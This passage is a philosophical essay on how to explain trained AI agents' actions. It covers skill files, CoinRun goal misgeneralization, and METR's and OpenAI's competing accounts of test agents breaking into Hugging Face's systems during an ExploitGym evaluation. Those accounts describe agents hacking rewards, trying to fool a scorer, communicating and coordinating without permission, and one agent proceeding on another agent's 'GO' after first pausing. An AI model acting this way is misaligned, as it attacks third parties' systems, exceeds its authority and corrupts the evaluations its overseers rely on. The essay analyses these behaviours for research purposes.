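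The average gain from the files was 28.8 percentage points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues think science gained more because pre-training gives models less of the specialised procedural knowledge that scientific tasks require. This fits Ryle's idea that maxims are for learners. But learners need some ability too. The weakest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, solved 16.0% of the tasks without files and gained only 4.1 points from them. The pattern isn't strict, since the second weakest model gained 16.8 points and one fairly strong model gained only 7.1. Li and colleagues also found that agents often failed after opening the right file. Ryle similarly said that a soldier must be able to apply Clausewitz's principles as well as accept them.

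An agent that already has a good method can do worse if it follows someone else's. Files lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, though never by more than 7.4 points. On one of them, an exam-scheduling task, Li and colleagues think a general recipe displaced a better approach the agents would have used on their own. Very long files helped much less than short ones, with an average gain of 0.7 points, but only five tasks had files that long.

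The limits of written instructions are clearest in robots. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which a language model decides what a robot should do next and calls on separate programs to do it. The model can load written knowledge about a task such as picking up a cup, but one of the other programs has to close the gripper. Telling the model to pick up the cup by its handle won't make that program better at grasping.

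Instructions can still make the robot more reliable. Suppose that a grasp succeeds with probability p, the robot always notices when it has failed, and each attempt is independent. If it can make up to k attempts, then

probability of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.6 and three attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94%. "Check that you are holding the cup, and try again if you aren't" is therefore very useful to write down, although each grasp is as clumsy as before. In practice, a robot may find it hard to tell whether it has succeeded, and if it fails because the cup is out of reach, it will probably fail again. Thea's designers let it work out what went wrong so that it can change its next attempt.

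The skill file for the board game also assumes that the agent already has many abilities. To follow rule 2, the agent must find its home row, recognise a counter that is one step away, and work out which of its counters can get there in time. Rule 3 mentions "the clearest path" without explaining how to judge one. More rules could help, but the agent would have to apply those as well, and Ryle's regress shows that the rules can't go on forever. At some point the agent has to rely on what it learned in training.

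If the agent then blocks a threat, it can cite rule 2 as its reason, and anyone can read the rule and object to it. But the agent may not have used the rule. Li and colleagues report that some agents acknowledge what is in a skill file but don't apply it. One could check by deleting rule 2 and giving the agent the same position again. If it still blocks, it had probably already learned to do so, and the rule at most describes that skill.

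## Which kind of explanation fits a learned action?

If an agent keeps blocking threats after someone deletes rule 2 from its skill file, the rule doesn't explain its blocks. We could explain them by the agent's training history, since similar moves earned rewards, or by the mechanism, the activity inside the network that leads from the board position to the move. We could also cite the move's goal, which is to stop the opponent winning, or the reason the agent gives. All four explanations may be true of the same move, but they can lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next, and they suggest different ways to correct it.

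### Causes and stances

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished the triggering cause of behaviour, which explains why it happens now, from the structuring cause, which explains why the system responds in this way at all. When a room gets cold and the heating comes on, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician's work in connecting the thermostat to the boiler. Sandis applies the distinction to robots, finding the structuring cause in their programming and the triggering cause in their surroundings. In a trained agent, rewards are much of the structuring cause. An opposing counter one step from home triggers the block, and the games the agent won by blocking explain why it responds to a threat this way. An opponent mostly needs to know what triggers a block, but a developer who wants to change how the agent plays also needs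 to know the structuring cause.

Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we ask what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. People playing against a chess program usually take the intentional stance, because they can't calculate what its circuits will do but can ask what a player who wanted to win would play. Dennett thought that if this stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the thing really has beliefs and desires. Many philosophers find that too generous, but the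 stance can be useful even if they are right. The reason an agent gives for an action is itself behaviour, to be interpreted from one of these same stances.

### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the video game from Ward and colleagues' test of intention, to measure how well agents handle levels they weren't trained on. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only getting the coin earns a reward. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want.

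An observer would see a well-trained agent on these levels jump over the obstacles and run to the coin. She might say that it was trying to get the coin or to reach the end of the level, and both explanations would fit its behavior on every level of this kind. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end, as in Ward and colleagues' example.

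Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent was still good at getting past obstacles, but it used this skill to go to the wrong place. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

The explanations that had agreed until then made different predictions:

| Explanation of why the agent runs right | What it predicts when the coin moves | What it suggests if the agent misses the coin |
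|---|---|---|
| History: running right led to the coin, which earned a reward | Nothing definite, since the rewards fit both goals | Put coins in more varied places during training |
| Mechanism: part of the network detects something and makes the agent run | It depends on what that part detects | Find that part and alter it |
| Goal: to get the coin | The agent goes to the coin | Look for an obstacle or a lack of skill |
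| Goal: to reach the end | The agent runs past the coin | Change what the agent pursues |
| Stated reason: "I'm going for the coin", if the agent could talk | The agent goes to the coin | Stop relying on what it says |

The design stance also gives the wrong answer here if we take the agent's design to be what its makers wanted, which was for it to get coins. With a trained system, we have to ask what the training produced, which may be something else.

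Someone who only counted coins would have missed much of this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it, presumably because it often ran into the coin on its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may show only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who saw just the first figure might have concluded that the trained agent wanted the coin but was rather bad at getting it.

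The same study suggests that the history of rewards alone can't determine which goal an agent will have, in this case the coin or the end of the level. A second agent, trained with a different learning method, began with the same kind of levels, then went on learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

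This is awkward for Dretske, who hoped that learning could explain how an internal state comes to represent something. On his account, training gives a state control over movement because the state carries information about, say, a coin, and from then on its function is to indicate coins. Beliefs can then explain behaviour by their content. But in CoinRun the coin was always at the end of the level, so whatever detected the end of the level also carried information about the coin. We can't tell from the training history which of the two the state has the function of indicating. Moving the coin shows what the agent responds to now, which is what most people want to know, but it doesn't show what the state's function is.

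History is much more useful for choosing a remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that the fault became less common as the training levels became more varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins wherever they were. We can identify the fault if we know that an agent pursues the end of the level, but we wouldn't think of this remedy without knowing how it came to do so.

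Even the goal is uncertain, because the agent might be trying to reach the end or just running right. One could test this by starting it at the right-hand end, with the coin on the left, and seeing whether it pushes against the wall. Each such test would rule out some descriptions of the goal but leave others.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had a computer-security task and had to find a piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it had succeeded. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Unlike the CoinRun agent, they wrote down their reasoning, so investigators could look for their motives in it.

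At first, the agents' motive seemed to be simple cheating. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers so they could pass the test, and that they might not have thought of this as cheating.

In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents already knew how to work out the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had got the flag in the intended way. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved that way, so they looked for information that might help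 them fool the scorer.

This belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. As with Othello, the agents' motivating reason may have been something false.

METR also had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The systems judged that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the systems had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

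OpenAI mostly explained the attack by what its models had learned to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four tendencies that contributed:

- reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend
- persisting with tasks that seem impossible
- communicating with other agents without permission
- adopting other agents' goals.

OpenAI traced some of these behaviours to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it, and earned a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It thinks the unauthorised communication began because the models generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together.

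These two accounts partly explain different things. METR describes what the agents were trying to achieve and what they believed, whereas OpenAI describes why its models were disposed to act like this when they got stuck. The first is closer to a triggering cause and the second to a structuring cause. METR deliberately did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

But OpenAI and METR also disagree about motive. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". If they only wanted the flags, agents that already had them should have stopped. Many continued for days, and OpenAI's own summary attributes this to their reasoning about the scorer. So METR's account of the main motive seems better, though some agents were probably also looking for solutions.

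The evidence for METR's account includes what the agents did as well as what they wrote. This matters because written reasoning often leaves out what decided an answer. If an agent thought the flag was enough, it would be hard to explain why it kept working after it had the flag.

One could test METR's explanation by repeating the evaluation in a properly sealed environment and convincing the agents that only the flag counts. If METR is right, most agents that have the flag should submit it and stop. OpenAI's explanation predicts that models with the same training will also cheat on other impossible tasks, including ones without a scorer. OpenAI has some evidence that impossible tasks matter. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. This also fits METR's account, since an agent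 that can solve its task properly has no need to fool the scorer.

A tendency also needs the right circumstances to produce an action. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. So the training history can't fully explain what happened in July.

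The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the agents attacked because they were wrong about the scorer, OpenAI could have told them how it worked. That might well have prevented the attack, but only by telling them that their cheating had already succeeded. Changing what they do when they can't solve a task would be better. OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

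That remedy depends on OpenAI being right about what caused the behavior. Cheating increased during training, but OpenAI says only that reinforcing it "may have contributed" to what the model did later. Training similar models with and without rewards for cheating would be a better test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such root causes and assess whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address them.

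The desire for a high score explains much of the agents' behaviour, but it does not obviously explain why some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, as METR found. METR also saw no sign of agents leaving the work to their peers. One agent considering such a risk wrote that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero", so it may have thought it had little to lose. Others described what they were doing as altruistic.

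Some people object to explaining the incident by the agents' motives at all. *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026), a blog post, complains that news coverage played up the models' agency and hid the people who trained and tested them. This is a good reason to mention the structuring causes, which include OpenAI's decisions about what to reward, but not to leave out the motives. Persistence and coordination explain how the agents could keep going for days, but not why they were still interested in a scorer when they already had the flags.

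### When to stop explaining by reasons

Explaining behaviour by reasons works only if the behaviour makes enough sense. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (Browning and Theunissen, 2026) compares the problem of interpreting language models' strange behaviour to one that social scientists have had in studying other cultures. When people seem to act irrationally, the observer may have misunderstood them, or they may really be irrational.

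A famous example comes from E. E. Evans-Pritchard's 1937 study of the Azande of central Africa, who believed that witchcraft passes from father to son. This seems to imply that if one man is proven to be a witch, all his male relatives are witches too, but the Azande didn't draw this conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch argued that they weren't trying to build a scientific theory, so an observer who presses the contradiction as a failure of logic has misunderstood what the beliefs are for.

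Browning and Theunissen favour "pragmatic" and "pluralist" approaches to such cases, which they think can help us decide when to call a model's behaviour irrational and explain it in non-rational terms. On this kind of view, the best form of explanation depends partly on what we need it for. This seems right, but it shouldn't mean that we can use whichever explanation we like. An explanation that cites reasons has to help us predict what the agent will do when the supposed reasons change.

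Ryd and colleagues' chess model is an easy case. It tended to answer any question about chess with a move, and its training history explains this better than any reason we could invent for it. We could say, for instance, that the model thought a demonstration would be clearer than an explanation, but if it gives a move whatever the question is, that reason wouldn't explain its answers. The training history also suggests the remedy, which is to include more ordinary questions in the training.

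One of the agents in the Hugging Face incident is a harder case. It wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that "GO authorization" had arrived, and continued. It may have acted for a bad reason, wrongly believing that the other agent could give permission. Or the word "GO" may have triggered the action regardless of who sent it. Researchers could replay the situation with the same message from a stranger, or with a message whose sender admits to having no authority. If the agent still went ahead, we should stop saying that it did so because it thought it had permission.

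Repeating a task many times can also help. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal. They divide models' errors into bias, which is the systematic part, and variance, which is the inconsistent part. In the standard version of this calculation,

average squared error = bias² + variance

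Suppose a CoinRun level is 100 steps long and the coin is at step 40. One agent always finishes at step 100. Its bias is 60 and its variance is 0, so its average squared error of 3,600 comes entirely from bias. Another agent finishes at step 10 half the time and at step 70 the other half. Its average finish is step 40, so its bias is 0 and its average squared error of 900 comes entirely from variance. It makes sense to ask what goal the first agent is pursuing, but the second may not be pursuing one.

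Consistent errors don't prove that an agent has a goal. An agent may always stop at the same ledge only because it can't get past it. To test this, we could lower the ledge and see whether the agent moves on. If it keeps finding new ways to get back to the ledge, being there may be its goal.

An agent can also have a goal and pursue it irrationally. *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026) tried to measure irrationality separately from bad values. Aligning models' values reduced irrationality but didn't remove it, and longer reasoning also helped, with diminishing returns. We can therefore explain part of what an agent does by its reasons and the rest in some other way. For example, someone who goes to the shop and locks herself out has a reason for going but usually none for leaving her keys behind.

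### Does only the mechanism explain?

Explanations that cite a network's goals, reasons or history might seem useful only until we have a complete account of its mechanism. The weights and the input fix the probability of everything the network does, so such an account would seem to leave nothing for the other explanations to add. Jaegwon Kim raised a similar problem about people. If what happens in someone's brain is enough to make her arm go up, it is hard to see what her wanting to raise it could contribute.

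A common reply is that explanations at different levels answer different questions. Hilary Putnam's example is a rigid square peg that fits through a square hole but not through a round hole of the same width. In principle, someone could explain this by calculating the path of every particle in the peg. But it is more helpful to say that the peg is too wide across its corners, because the same explanation applies to pegs made of other materials.

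The CoinRun results illustrate the same point. Different researchers trained their own agents on levels with the coin at the far right, and these agents also ran past the coin when it was moved, though their weights were almost certainly different. A complete description of the first agent's weights would explain why it jumped at a particular moment, but wouldn't by itself give us a reason to expect the same fault in the next agent. The training history does give us that reason. Although the mechanism influences every action, the coin's position during training is a better starting point for predicting which agents will have this fault.

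Even if this reply is right, what researchers find inside a network could still refute some explanations. "It wanted the coin" and "it wanted to reach the end" answer the same question, so at most one of them can be the full answer. Claims about reasons also imply something about the mechanism. METR's account, for example, implies that something in the models kept track of what they believed about the scorer and influenced what they did. METR and OpenAI both relied on what the agents wrote and did. If researchers could remove that belief from a model's internal activity and the agents still attacked, METR's explanation would be wrong, however often the agents had mentioned the scorer.
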